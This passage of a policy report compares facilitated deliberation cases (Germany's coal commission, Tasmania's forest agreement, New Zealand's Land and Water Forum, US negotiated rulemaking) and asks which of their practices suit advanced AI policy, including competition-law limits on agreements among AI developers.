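The guidelines had some influence later. A 2004 EU law required member states to make sure larger hydropower projects respected them before approving the projects for carbon credits. In 2011 the hydropower industry, working with banks, governments and environmental groups, published a protocol that covers many of the same subjects. But the protocol only scores projects, so a developer can still build a dam that scores badly.

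### The German coal commission

In 2018 coal produced about 35% of Germany's electricity. Much of the coal was lignite, a soft brown coal that companies dig out of open pits, sometimes after demolishing the villages on top. Lignite mines and power plants employed about 20,000 people directly. Climate activists fought the energy company RWE over its plan to clear Hambach Forest for a mine, until a court stopped the clearing.

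That June the government gave the problem to a commission with 28 voting members from power companies, business associations, unions, environmental groups, mining regions and universities. WRI's *Germany's "Coal Commission"* adds that eight federal ministries, the chancellor's office and the states sent people to the plenary sessions, so the government would have found it hard to claim later that the result was a surprise.

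The members held 13 plenaries, with working groups on energy and climate and on the regional economy, according to the Ecologic Institute. They started from a forecast that existing policies would cut the energy sector's emissions from 313 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2017 to about 280 million by 2020. The target for 2030 was 175 to 183 million, so the two sides had a gap of roughly 100 million tonnes to bargain over.

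They finished on January 26, 2019, after a last session of about 21 hours. Clean Energy Wire's *German commission proposes coal exit by 2038* reports that 27 of the 28 voted for the deal. Environmental groups got an end date and early closures, mining regions got a promise of support, and plant owners got compensation. The commission also proposed at least €2 billion a year to protect electricity users from higher prices. Nearly all of the money was to come from the federal budget, which made it much easier for everyone to agree.

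The only vote against the package came from the representative of villages in Lusatia, in eastern Germany, who had no assurance that the mines would spare them. In *Submission 248* to the New South Wales Parliament in Australia, a co-chair of the commission later called the vote unanimous, apart from a member whose town was "to be destroyed anyway". The vote count alone does not show that the harm could fall on the people this member represented. Four other members voted for the package but recorded their view that 2038 was too late.

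The commission could only advise, but the government promised to carry out its recommendations exactly. On July 3, 2020, parliament passed a law that followed some of them more closely than others.

| | The commission's proposal | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of coal power | 2038, or 2035 if possible | The 2020 law kept 2038; a later deal set 2030 for lignite in the Rhineland |
| Lignite closures from 2023 to 2030 | Steady | The 2020 plan put most of them in 2028 and 2029 |
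| Plants built but not yet running | Agree with the owners not to start them | Datteln 4, the only such plant, opened in 2020 |
| Support for mining regions | About €40 billion over 20 years, by press estimates | €40 billion |
| Compensation for lignite operators | By negotiation, or by law if talks failed | €4.35 billion, of which RWE got €2.6 billion |
| Official reviews | 2023, 2026 and 2029 | The government postponed its 2026 report to 2027 |

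Eight former members protested in January 2020, as soon as the federal government and the coal states had announced their plan. They included Barbara Praetorius, one of the commission's chairs, and people from all the environmental groups that had taken part. Praetorius, Bandt and colleagues (2020), in *Stellungnahme der ehemaligen Mitglieder der Kommission Wachstum, Strukturwandel und Beschäftigung (KWSB)*, wrote that they had agreed only because closures would be steady and no new plant would open. They calculated that the lignite plants alone would emit about 40 million extra tonnes by 2030. That is about an eighth of what the energy sector emitted in 2017. (The Öko-Institut, a research institute, gave the same figure. One of its researchers, Felix Matthes, was among the eight.)

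RWE's chief executive, Rolf Martin Schmitz, answered that the deal required a gradual fall in emissions, not continuous closures of lignite plants. Clean Energy Wire's *Former coal commission members say German government breached landmark exit compromise* points out that, under the deal's text, both were supposed to be "steady". Peter Altmaier, the economy minister, had a better argument. He conceded that closures would be uneven, but said the power system would need time to adjust after the last nuclear plants shut, which the government then planned for the end of 2022. That may have been a good reason to change the deal, but the people who had made concessions for it had no part in changing it.

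Others thought the law was close enough to the commission's recommendations. Agora Energiewende's *What's the timeline for Germany's coal phase out?* (2020) describes it as "more or less following" the commission, and the lignite industry told the Bundestag that it kept the main recommendations. The law did keep the money and the end date, but not the schedule, which was what the environmental groups had bargained for. Kai Niebert, one of the eight, complained that the plan satisfied nearly every interest "except climate action".

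The deal may not have calmed the public, either. An analysis of Twitter posts in MCC's *Kohleausstieg* (2022) found that debate about coal became more polarized after the agreement. People who argue on Twitter are not a representative sample of Germans, but the finding counts against the eight's claim that the compromise had largely settled the conflict.

### The coal exit in 2026

Since then, the coal exit has moved faster than the law requires. In 2022 the government and RWE agreed to end lignite power in North Rhine-Westphalia by March 2030, eight years early. The same year, Russia cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany, and Germany brought more than a dozen fossil-fuel plants back into the market under temporary rules that expired in March 2024.

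In September 2026 the grid regulator announced that so many coal plants had left the market voluntarily that capacity was already below the limit for 2029. According to the power company EnBW, plants are leaving because carbon prices and cheap renewables are making coal unprofitable (Collins and Wettengel, 2026, *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed as plants*). The commission was not responsible for European carbon prices, so the early closures would probably have happened without it.

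The 2030 date is less secure than it looks. The government can choose to keep 3.6 gigawatts of RWE's lignite plants on standby until 2033, and its delay in publishing the 2026 report has led traders to expect it to do so. RWE says nothing has changed, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany may continue to run some coal plants* (2026). Germany has also worried about gas since the US and Israel went to war with Iran. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany plans to ready coal and oil power plants for gas emergency* (2026) describes a draft law that would require coal and oil plants to stand ready until March 2028, for use only in a declared gas shortage. The government is also considering ending coal power nationwide in 2035, according to Moravanský's *Německá vláda plánuje dřívější odklon od uhlí* (2026).

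### The Tasmanian forest agreement

Loggers and environmentalists had fought over Tasmania's native forests for decades. Then buyers abroad began to want less wood from native forests, and in 2010 Gunns, the state's biggest timber company, decided to stop logging them. The rest of the industry could no longer expect to do well by carrying on as before, and it started talks with environmentalists that year.

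The signatories of the *Tasmanian Forest Agreement 2012* (2012) included associations of sawmillers and contractors, the main forestry union, the Wilderness Society and Environment Tasmania. The state and federal governments had appointed an independent group, led by the academic Jonathan West, to establish the facts. It examined how much wood the industry needed and how valuable the disputed forests were for conservation.

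In the deal of November 22, 2012, the industry accepted about 500,000 hectares of future reserves and a smaller guaranteed supply of wood from state forests. The environmental groups agreed to support the Tasmanian timber brand. Their support had commercial value because they had spent years persuading customers not to buy the timber.

The state parliament enacted the agreement on April 30, 2013. *A Guide to the Tasmanian Forests Agreement Law*, by the environmental law office EDO, explains that the act changed the wood supply, set up a process for creating reserves, and provided compensation for people who lost money. A Special Council would report to parliament on how well it was working. The premier and her deputy (Giddings and Green, 2013) celebrated the vote and accused the opposition Liberal Party of trying to wreck the agreement from the start.

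Before passing the bill, the upper house had amended it so that only about 100,000 hectares could become reserves in 2013. The other 390,000 could follow only after the state's forestry company won certification for sustainable logging and the Special Council reported. A cautious legislator could defend these conditions as a way to make the environmental groups keep their side of the bargain. They also meant that most of the land had still not become reserves when the Liberals won the election of March 2014.

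The new government repealed the act that September. *Tasmania scraps 'peace deal' that protects native forests* (Hopkin, 2014) reports that about 400,000 hectares lost their protection, though a moratorium prevented anyone from considering logging them for six years. The repeal act renamed the "future reserve land" as "future potential production forest land". The moratorium ended in 2020.

About 100,000 hectares of reserves survived because the previous government had already proclaimed them in December 2013, according to EDO's *Rebuilding the Forestry Industry Act 2014 Tasmania*. Much of that land is also protected as World Heritage. In June 2013 the World Heritage Committee agreed to add about 170,000 hectares to the Tasmanian Wilderness World Heritage Area, and the *Conservation Agreement* from Tasmania's Department of State Growth shows that 85,700 of them overlap with the new reserves.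 Australia's federal government had also changed, and in 2014 the new government asked the committee to take 74,000 hectares back off the list, but the committee refused.

### New Zealand's Land and Water Forum

New Zealand's dairy farms were growing, its rivers were getting dirtier, and farmers, power companies and cities wanted the same water. In 2009 the government asked a new Land and Water Forum to recommend reforms. The forum had 58 member organizations, according to Mondaq's *Land and Water Forum report*. A Small Group of 21 wrote the forum's report, with officials observing. The group included the dairy company Fonterra, Federated Farmers, the Environmental Defence Society, and Fish and Game, which represents anglers and hunters.

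The Small Group worked from reports and articles the other members had prepared. The Land and Water Forum (2010) called its first report "a beginning, not an end" and accepted that the government would have choices to make. At the government's request, members then discussed it with more than 1,200 people around the country, most of whom wanted quick action.

By the end of 2012 the Land and Water Forum had published three reports with 149 recommendations, by Scoop's count. It reached consensus by treating them as one package, so that farmers who accepted limits on pollution could see what they got in return on water supply. Members failed to agree on only one point in the third report, whether people should be able to appeal against the substance of a plan that a local group had negotiated, and they recorded the alternatives. The forum also warned that carrying out only part of the package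 could end the consensus.

The government acted on some of the advice, issuing a national policy on fresh water in 2011 and adding minimum standards for rivers and lakes in 2014. When Fish and Game left in November 2015, the environment minister, Nick Smith, told RNZ (2015) that the government had acted on a "good number" of the recommendations, though he didn't have the list in front of him. The groups that left put the share at no more than 10%, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Working on Water*. Ten percent of the 149 recommendations is about 15, and both sides could be right if those were the major ones.

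Four groups eventually left, and NZ Herald's *What has it achieved?* reports different reasons for their departures. Fish and Game felt muzzled because it thought members could not lobby ministers directly, though other environmental groups in the forum had kept speaking out. ECO, an alliance of environmental groups, thought the government was choosing the recommendations it liked and was in no hurry to act on the rest. Federated Mountain Clubs feared that staying would look like endorsing poor policy.

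Forest & Bird, a conservation group, had urged the government in 2012 to adopt the forum's whole package. It left the forum after the government promised to make 90% of rivers swimmable by 2040 under a standard that, according to the group's maps, excluded most small rivers and streams. The group told InfrastructureNews that the government had ignored most of the forum's recommendations on ecological health.

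The forum suspended itself in 2018 after nine years and five reports. Smellie reports in *Land and Water Forum* that the forum's last request was for a national Land and Water Commission to provide direction and oversight. In 2015 the forum had recommended that farmers keep livestock out of most waterways by 2030. A Labour-led government made similar rules in 2020, and the next government loosened some of them in 2024.

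### What makes an agreement last

Four cases can't separate one cause from another, but they are a fair test of the safeguards that people usually recommend.

A deal seems more likely to become law if the decision-maker makes a promise before the talks end. In Tasmania, the state and federal governments signed an agreement in 2011 to support the talks, and parliament acted within about five months of the final deal. Germany's government set up its commission and promised to follow the result, and its law took 18 months. The dams commission had no such promise from the governments that build dams, and New Zealand's forum had none either. But Tasmania also gives a reason not to rely on a promise, because the one made there bound only the politicians who made it.

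Compensating those who lost out worked best in Germany. The €40 billion for mining regions arrives over many years, which gives even a conservative state premier who dislikes climate policy a reason to defend the law. Tasmania also compensated people, but a contractor who has taken a payment to leave the industry has little reason to defend the agreement afterwards. Payments can also be wasteful. Praetorius and colleagues objected to paying owners to close plants that were already unprofitable or had largely recovered their costs, and argued that the money could weaken the effect of carbon prices.

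The dams commission's experience suggests that turning an agreement into law is better than leaving it as advice. But Tasmania's act lasted only 16 months. Land that the government had already put into reserves or that an international body had listed stayed protected, while land still waiting for conditions to be met lost its protection. Making protection conditional reassured skeptics, but the delay made it easy for the next government to cancel the deal. A party that fears a change of government should probably ask for its most important gains first, even if it has to accept less.

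Germany has the strongest monitoring. Its grid regulator compares coal capacity with a legal limit and can order plants to close without compensation. In New Zealand, by contrast, a minister and the departing groups could not agree on whether the government had carried out a tenth of the advice or much more. But monitoring has to measure the right thing. The German limit is on capacity, while the eight former members were complaining about emissions, which depend on which plants close and how much the others run. In Tasmania, the Special Council could report to parliament but could not stop it from repealing the law.

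A procedure for revision lets a deal be adjusted in an emergency. Germany brought coal plants back in 2022 under temporary rules, and the coal exit resumed when they expired. The eight former members also gave the fixed review dates as one reason they had accepted a weak timetable. They might trust those dates less now that the government has postponed its 2026 report. New Zealand's forum is the main evidence against expecting much from revision alone. It kept meeting and improving its advice for nine years, but its members came to disagree with the government more than they had ever disagreed with each other.

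Tasmania is also the clearest evidence for seeking support across parties. The Liberals had openly opposed the agreement, so the signatories knew it might not outlast the next election. German governments of different parties have kept the coal exit since 2020, but the far-right AfD, which led national polls in August 2026, wants to reverse it. Coal plants have kept closing anyway, so an agreement may survive without every party's support if the market is moving the same way. An AfD government could repeal the coal law as quickly as Tasmania's Liberals repealed the forest law, but it would then have to find companies willing to run old plants at a loss, or pay them to do it.

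## What studies of many cases show

To find out how often facilitated deliberation works, researchers have to define success and then compare many cases. Most of the comparative evidence comes from negotiated rulemaking, because US agencies announce these negotiations publicly and anyone can look up how each one ended.

### Why success is hard to measure

An agreement can satisfy everyone who signed it and still take years to put into effect, end up in court or do little good. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) describes a rule on cleaner gasoline that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) negotiated in 1991 with environmental groups and the oil, car and renewable-fuel industries. One report called their agreement "nearly litigation-proof". The final rule took three years, and two oil industry challengers went to court within ten days of its publication. Drivers then complained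 of headaches and higher prices. Venezuela and Brazil, which had not taken part in the talks, got the World Trade Organization to strike down part of the rule.

Researchers would record this as a success if they counted agreements but a failure if they counted lawsuits, and neither count measures whether the air got cleaner.

Conveners also choose which disputes to negotiate, and they prefer ones that look solvable. Suppose opponents sue over 20% of easy rules and 50% of hard ones, whatever procedure the agency uses. If the agency negotiates only the easy rules, opponents will sue over a much smaller share of its negotiated rules than of the rest, even though negotiating made no difference. Randomly choosing which rules to negotiate would solve this problem, but no agency has tried it.

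### Did negotiation save time?

Coglianese searched the *Federal Register*, where agencies announce their negotiations, and checked the results against lists from the Administrative Conference. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings. They had issued a final rule in 35 and abandoned 13, and the other 19 were still pending. He counted a negotiation as abandoned if the agency never started it, broke it off before seeking even a limited agreement, or dropped the rule altogether, so the 13 don't include talks that ran their course without full consensus.

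The quickest of the 35 rules, about drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days. The slowest, which protected farmworkers from pesticides, took nearly seven years. One of the parties had left that negotiation.

To compare these times with ordinary rulemaking, Coglianese focused on EPA, which had completed 12 negotiated rules, more than any other agency. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had found in 1992 that substantial EPA rules took 3.0 years on average, while four negotiated ones averaged 2.1. The Clinton administration used this result to promote negotiation. But Coglianese found that the full set of 12 negotiated rules averaged 2.8 years.

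Even this small saving may come from how Coglianese measured time. He counted from when EPA announced that it would form a committee. Kerwin and Furlong counted from when a rule entered the agency's internal tracking system, which for the four rules in both studies was about four months earlier. If the other eight rules needed as much preparation, negotiation saved no time.

*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) summarizes the objections of Philip Harter, the lawyer who had designed the procedure. Harter argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had treated an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. With these corrections, he calculated that negotiation cut EPA's time by about 32%.

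One rule can make a large difference in a sample of 12. Without the farmworker rule, the other 11 average about 2.4 years on Coglianese's figures. But an agency deciding whether to negotiate cannot know in advance which talks will break down, so it needs an average that includes the failures.

Harter also pointed out that a rule on leaks from chemical equipment was late because Congress had changed the law. Coglianese replied that new laws delay ordinary rules too, so a researcher cannot excuse such delays for negotiated rules alone. Coglianese (2001) later stood by his original findings in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* and wrote that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research.

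Other evidence is closer to Coglianese's view. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1999 study that found negotiation had "no discernible effect" on the time between a proposed rule and the final one. The Education Department reported in the 1990s that negotiation had saved it no significant time. Negotiation probably saves a few months at best, and it takes more effort. An early EPA review reported that the managers who negotiated for the agency spent far more time on those talks than they usually spent on a rule.

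### Did it prevent lawsuits?

Coglianese used court and agency records to count how often opponents sued over EPA's rules. They challenged 26% of the rules that EPA issued from 1987 to 1991, and 35% of significant national rules from 1980 to 1991 under two major laws, on air pollution and hazardous waste. They challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules. For years, officials and scholars had repeated that opponents sued over more than 80% of EPA's rules. Coglianese traced that figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no systematic count behind it.

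With only twelve negotiated rules, the figures don't show that negotiating causes lawsuits. If the true rate for negotiated rules were also 35%, chance alone would produce six or more challenges about one time in five. The figures fit much less well with the Clinton administration's claim that negotiation had cut the rate to 20%, because six or more challenges would then occur only about one time in 50.

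Harter objected that none of the challenged rules reflected the consensus that the participants had proposed. If so, EPA might have avoided the lawsuits by following that consensus. EPA's departures from it may explain some of the lawsuits. For example, the American Water Works Association sat on the committee for a drinking-water rule, then sued over a monitoring procedure that it said had not been in the proposed rule.

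But a rule on wood furniture coatings is a counterexample. Environmental groups feared that furniture makers would switch to other hazardous chemicals, so the parties agreed to list a number of these as "of potential concern". Furniture makers weren't using those chemicals, so the list presumably had little effect on them. The agreement came partly at the expense of three chemical industry trade associations, which had no seats in the negotiation and then sued over the list.

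Coglianese argues that negotiation also creates new things to fight about, such as who got a seat, what the agreement meant and whether the agency kept to it. The oil industry and EPA later disagreed about whether the gasoline agreement ruled out a second phase of limits, which it didn't mention. Expectations also matter. A company is annoyed when an agency ignores its written comments, but it will feel cheated if the agency drops something the company won by making a concession.

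Freeman and Langbein reply that counting lawsuits is of little use without knowing the reasons for them, since a suit over one definition counts the same as a suit over the whole rule. This criticism is fair, and it applies to the rule on chemical leaks, where most of the industry's objections concerned parts that nobody had negotiated. But the industry also objected to some negotiated parts, including a requirement for compressors that it had overlooked during the talks.

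### Were the negotiated rules easier or harder?

How to interpret these figures depends on which rules EPA chose to negotiate. Coglianese thinks it chose the easier ones. The agency's guidelines favored rules with few affected parties and a good chance of consensus, and an internal report described the negotiated rules as "second-tier". EPA did not negotiate its national air-quality standards for ozone and particulates, which affect nearly every industry. If he is right, the negotiated rules should have been finished sooner and drawn fewer lawsuits even without negotiation, so their ordinary record is disappointing.

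Schuck and Kochevar report that other commentators believe the opposite, that some of the rules in his sample were unusually likely to take a long time or end up in court. There is some evidence for this. In the interviews described below, researchers scored each rule's complexity by how many issues and opposing sides the participants could identify. Negotiated rules averaged 4.1 and ordinary rules 2.5. But people who have spent months in a negotiation will naturally notice more issues. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for how much participants had learned, though the adjustment may not fully remove the problem.

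Nobody has settled whether the rules chosen for negotiation were harder or easier than average. If they were harder, negotiation may have made them no worse than average. If they were easier, it may have added nothing. Either way, a convener should not promise the parties that an agreement will keep them out of court.

### What participants thought of it

The evidence looks better for negotiation when researchers ask the people who took part. For *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency*, Kerwin and Langbein (1995) interviewed 101 participants from eight of EPA's negotiations, for 60 to 90 minutes each. In a second phase, they interviewed about 50 participants in six ordinary EPA rulemakings. They matched the two sets of rules on features such as subject, date and depth of disagreement. Each person answered the same questions about one rule, and the researchers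 used the answers to compare the two procedures.

Negotiators and ordinary participants differed most in what they learned. Freeman and Langbein report that 62% of the negotiators mentioned new technical information, a better grasp of the issue or new information about other parties' positions, compared with 17% of the ordinary participants. Nearly a fifth of the ordinary participants, but no negotiators, said they had learned nothing new. The negotiators named each other as a source of learning almost four times as often as they named EPA. This is plausible because people who file written comments with an agency rarely have to listen to their opponents explain their positions.

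**Satisfaction.** Negotiators also gave the process higher overall ratings, on a scale from −5 to +5, partly because they thought the resulting rule was better. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of issue, the person's affiliation and how much the rule benefited their organization. Freeman and Langbein call this a "legitimacy benefit" and consider it more important than time or lawsuits. They think opponents of negotiation should now have to explain when agencies ought to avoid it.

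**Rule quality.** Participants rated negotiated rules as more efficient and more cost-effective, but the researchers did not independently measure whether the rules reduced more pollution or cost less. Coglianese made a similar criticism of Harter in 2001, writing that Harter had no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better.

Among negotiators, 48% thought some party had too much influence, compared with 44% of participants in ordinary rulemaking. The two groups found EPA about equally responsive overall. Negotiators had more effect on the proposed rule, while participants in ordinary rulemaking had more effect on the changes between the proposal and the final version. These results count against critics' fear that negotiation gives industry control of the agency.

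These results should be read with caution for several reasons. Only six of the 101 negotiators came from the one negotiation in the sample that failed. The researchers wanted to include the contentious farmworker rule, but dropped it because they couldn't locate enough of the people involved. The negotiators included EPA staff, who gave negotiation its highest ratings, while the second group had no EPA staff. Adjusting for affiliation helps correct for this difference, but the sample was small. Langbein was also assessing her own study, and EPA supported the research for the article she wrote with Freeman.

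People who have spent months negotiating a rule may also persuade themselves that they like it. Freeman and Langbein think this doesn't matter much, because the participants accept the rule either way, and they note that 95% of the negotiators named something they disliked. Acceptance is worth having if it makes people more willing to comply, although nobody has compared compliance with the two kinds of rule. But satisfaction that comes from the effort invested is not evidence that the rule is good. Nobody interviewed outsiders either, such as the chemical companies that objected to the furniture rule.

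### Who has more influence

The interviews also show how unequal the parties were. Large businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research and information for a negotiation, while state governments spent $2,260. Environmental groups were near the low end, yet they estimated that a negotiation took about half of their available resources, compared with an average of 26% for all participants. With so few organizations, these differences were not statistically significant, but they all suggest the same inequality.

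Smaller groups also found it harder to decide whether to join. Some would have preferred ordinary rulemaking, which takes less time, but feared that staying out would damage their interests. After joining, they depended on others for technical information. Among environmental representatives, 41% thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of general business representatives.

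Freeman and Langbein point out that ordinary rulemaking had similar gaps and conclude that negotiation did not make them worse. Two years later, Langbein (2002) compared the two procedures at EPA again in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*. She found that negotiated rules appeared more responsive to the parties, but that outcomes were unequal under both procedures and "may be more unequal" under negotiation.

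These findings are compatible. Suppose that, on some scale of influence, ordinary rulemaking gives a small environmental group 2 and a large company 5, and negotiation raises them to 3 and 8. Both have gained and may report being more satisfied, but the gap between them has grown from 3 to 5, which a satisfaction survey would not detect. If the two want opposite things, the company will win more often than before.

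Langbein's wording is tentative, and her evidence comes from a single agency. Her findings are still a good reason for conveners to ask what each party gained, as well as whether everyone felt heard.

### Three hundred environmental decisions

Research on negotiated rulemaking mostly concerns one agency in the 1980s and 1990s. By contrast, *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?* (Jager, Challies and colleagues, 2019) analyzes 307 published case studies of public environmental decisions in 23 Western democracies. It uses a *case survey*, in which researchers score each case study on the same set of questions so that they can analyze the results statistically.

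They scored each case on who took part, how the participants communicated, and how much influence over the decision the authority gave them. They then compared these scores with the environmental standard of the resulting plan, permit or other output.

Several features of participation were highly correlated with stronger environmental results, but most of these correlations largely disappeared when the researchers accounted for what the public authority had wanted from the beginning. Authorities that favored strong protection also tended to run more intensive participation. An environment ministry that holds a long series of workshops open to everyone and then protects a wetland may have intended to protect it all along.

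Delegating influence still made a difference after this adjustment. Among the forms of communication, only the more demanding ones, such as deliberation, predicted better results. Protection was weaker when participants included representatives of interests that wanted to exploit the resource. The presence of civil society groups had no significant effect on conservation, but citizens' participation was associated with better results on health and in disputes over where to put an unpopular facility. Intensive communication helped where earlier attempts to reach a decision had failed.

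The finished analysis, from 2023, covers 305 cases in 22 countries and is more favorable to participation. Delegated power, intensive communication and the representation of different groups all affected the results, even after adjustment for the authority's goals. Delegated power was again the most reliable predictor. Intensive communication predicted stronger provisions on conservation but not on environmental health. Participants' views on the environment also mattered a lot.

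The two versions agree most closely on delegation, so it deserves the most weight. But delegating power to a group that mostly wants weaker rules will presumably produce weaker rules.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Scholars choose which cases to write up, and may prefer striking successes and failures to dull ones. The scores also measure only the text of a decision, not what happened afterwards. Germany's coal deal, for example, would have scored well for promising steady closures, but the government later dropped that promise.

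### Standing initiatives on corporate conduct

Some multi-stakeholder bodies are permanent. Companies, nonprofits and sometimes governments run them jointly to set standards for an industry and check whether members comply. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, is one of the best known. In 2020 MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that had studied such bodies for a decade, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a review of 40 of them.

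The reviewers found that these initiatives seldom gave governing power to the people they were meant to protect, such as plantation workers or villagers near a mine. Many had weak standards and poor methods for detecting abuses, and they offered victims little chance of a remedy. The reviewers concluded that the initiatives can be good for dialogue and building trust, but that nobody should rely on them to protect human rights or treat them as a substitute for regulation.

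Defenders can answer that many of these bodies never set out to replace the law and often work in countries where the government enforces very little. If so, the fair comparison is with no initiative at all. MSI Integrity's review had no matched group of companies or communities without an initiative, so it cannot show how much better or worse off people would have been without one. It did find little evidence of benefit after many years, and bodies that advertise their standards to consumers should be able to supply that evidence.

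The criticism applies only partly to a temporary commission, which doesn't certify anyone and has no membership fees to protect. It applies more directly if the commission creates a permanent body to monitor its agreement. Access Now made a complaint similar to MSI Integrity's in the same year, saying that membership in the Partnership on AI had not changed how the companies behaved.

### The evidence for each claimed benefit

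| Claimed benefit | Best evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 35 of 67 announced US negotiations had produced a final rule by the end of 1996, and agencies had abandoned 13 | Agencies chose rules that looked solvable, and a final rule did not always mean full consensus |
| Speed | EPA's negotiated rules took 2.8 years on average, against 3.0 for comparable rules | The two averages start the clock at different points, and one slow rule changes the result |
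| Fewer lawsuits | None so far: opponents challenged 6 of EPA's 12 negotiated rules, against 35% of significant rules under two major laws | The sample is too small to show whether negotiation raises or lowers the rate |
| Learning | 62% of negotiators reported new knowledge of these kinds, against 17% of ordinary participants | People described their own learning, often years later |
| Satisfaction | Negotiators gave higher ratings even after adjustments for affiliation and benefit | Few came from failed talks, and nobody asked outsiders |
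| Better rules | Participants rated negotiated rules as more efficient | Nobody measured the rules' actual costs and effects |
| Fairer influence | Freeman and Langbein found similar gaps under both procedures | Langbein later found that negotiated outcomes may be more unequal |
| Stronger environmental protection | In about 300 cases, delegating power went with stronger plans and permits | Scholars had chosen the cases, and the scores leave out what happened afterwards |
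| Better corporate conduct | MSI Integrity found little evidence of it in 40 standing initiatives | The review had no comparison group |

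## Which practices suit advanced AI policy

Most of the evidence for facilitated deliberation comes from disputes over pollution, land and water. AI changes faster than any of these, a few companies hold the evidence about it, and some of the possible harms would be permanent. A convener can still use most of the method, but nearly every part needs some adjustment.

### How the conditions differ

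The Keystone participants spent nine months on nuclear power, and the reactors they were discussing hardly changed in that time, but AI models can change a lot over a similar period. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built the simulation, estimates that its 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. The institute then built harder networks. By December 1, two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

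Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team defended the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. So the test doesn't show that a customer could break into a real company with the public version. But if a commission had spent the summer establishing that AI could beat only weakly defended networks, its finding would have been out of date by December.

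Congress has seen its own AI recommendations go out of date. In December 2024, a House task force under Jay Obernolte published a long report on AI policy. Less than two years later, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the report's principles and proposed laws, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Johnson also called consensus "elusive", and he may have had political reasons for setting the report aside.

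How well a model can hack may change within months, but the number of people trained to audit a developer and the list of records they need to see change more slowly. Where possible, a convener should choose questions about things that change slowly.

The parties also have unequal access to the evidence. Both sides in a dispute over a river can have the water tested, but in AI a few companies control the strongest models, the records of how they behave, and much of the expertise needed to test them. Katy Knight heads the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation that works on technology and society. In *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, she points out that governments and charities make expensive decisions using information from the companies they are trying to govern.

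A dam can permanently flood a valley, and an old forest takes centuries to grow back, but that damage stays in one place. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and people later discover that the model can help build a biological weapon, nobody can collect all the copies. The UN's scientific panel warned in its preliminary report that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Developers can fairly answer that this argument would justify restricting almost any new technology. A commission therefore has to discuss how much evidence is enough to act on each kind of harm, whereas the parties to most river disputes can leave that question until someone has tried a remedy.

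The people a dam would displace usually know who they are and can choose someone to speak for them, but an AI model released in California may affect people in every country. The UN panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). People in most other countries can't vote out the AI companies' home governments, and their own countries have little they could withhold from the companies.

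Rivalry between states makes restraint harder too. Germany could close coal plants without worrying that another country would gain a military advantage. President Trump describes AI as a race with China that has no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A government that believes this will treat any slowdown as a loss unless its rival slows down as well.

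### Competition law

Frontier developers are competitors, so antitrust law limits what they can agree on. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several developers agree to release models more slowly, their customers get fewer products, and a court may not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court would not let it defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

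Agreements can also make products worse for the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had met to discuss technical matters, which is legal, but then agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree to show auditors no more than a certain set of records.

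How much this matters depends on what the companies want to do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for developers to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from democratic governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both positions are reasonable, since a company can hire an auditor on its own, but a joint limit on the pace of progress would probably need a law or an exemption.

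A facilitated commission faces less legal risk if it recommends a rule to the government. US law generally protects companies that jointly petition for a law, even one that would reduce competition. But in 1988 the Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover steel conduit makers who had packed a private association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code. Balanced membership therefore helps a commission legally as well as politically.

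The commission can also set ground rules that keep prices, customers and release dates off the agenda, and have a competition lawyer attend the meetings. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

### Which practices carry over

| Practice | Does it transfer? | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict assessment | Yes | Recheck the parties' prospects before bargaining |
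| Balanced seats | With changes | Choose a question that one country can settle |
| Joint fact-finding | With changes | Put readers inside the companies and date every finding |
| Single negotiating text | Yes | None needed |
| Packages | With changes | Agree on minimum protections before trading |
| Contingent agreements | With changes | Set an early trigger and define the test closely |
| Backstop | Within a country, but not between rival states | Use laws and liability that already exist |
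| Monitoring | With changes | Give monitors continuing access |
| Scheduled revision | With changes | Review within months and set a penalty for missing the date |

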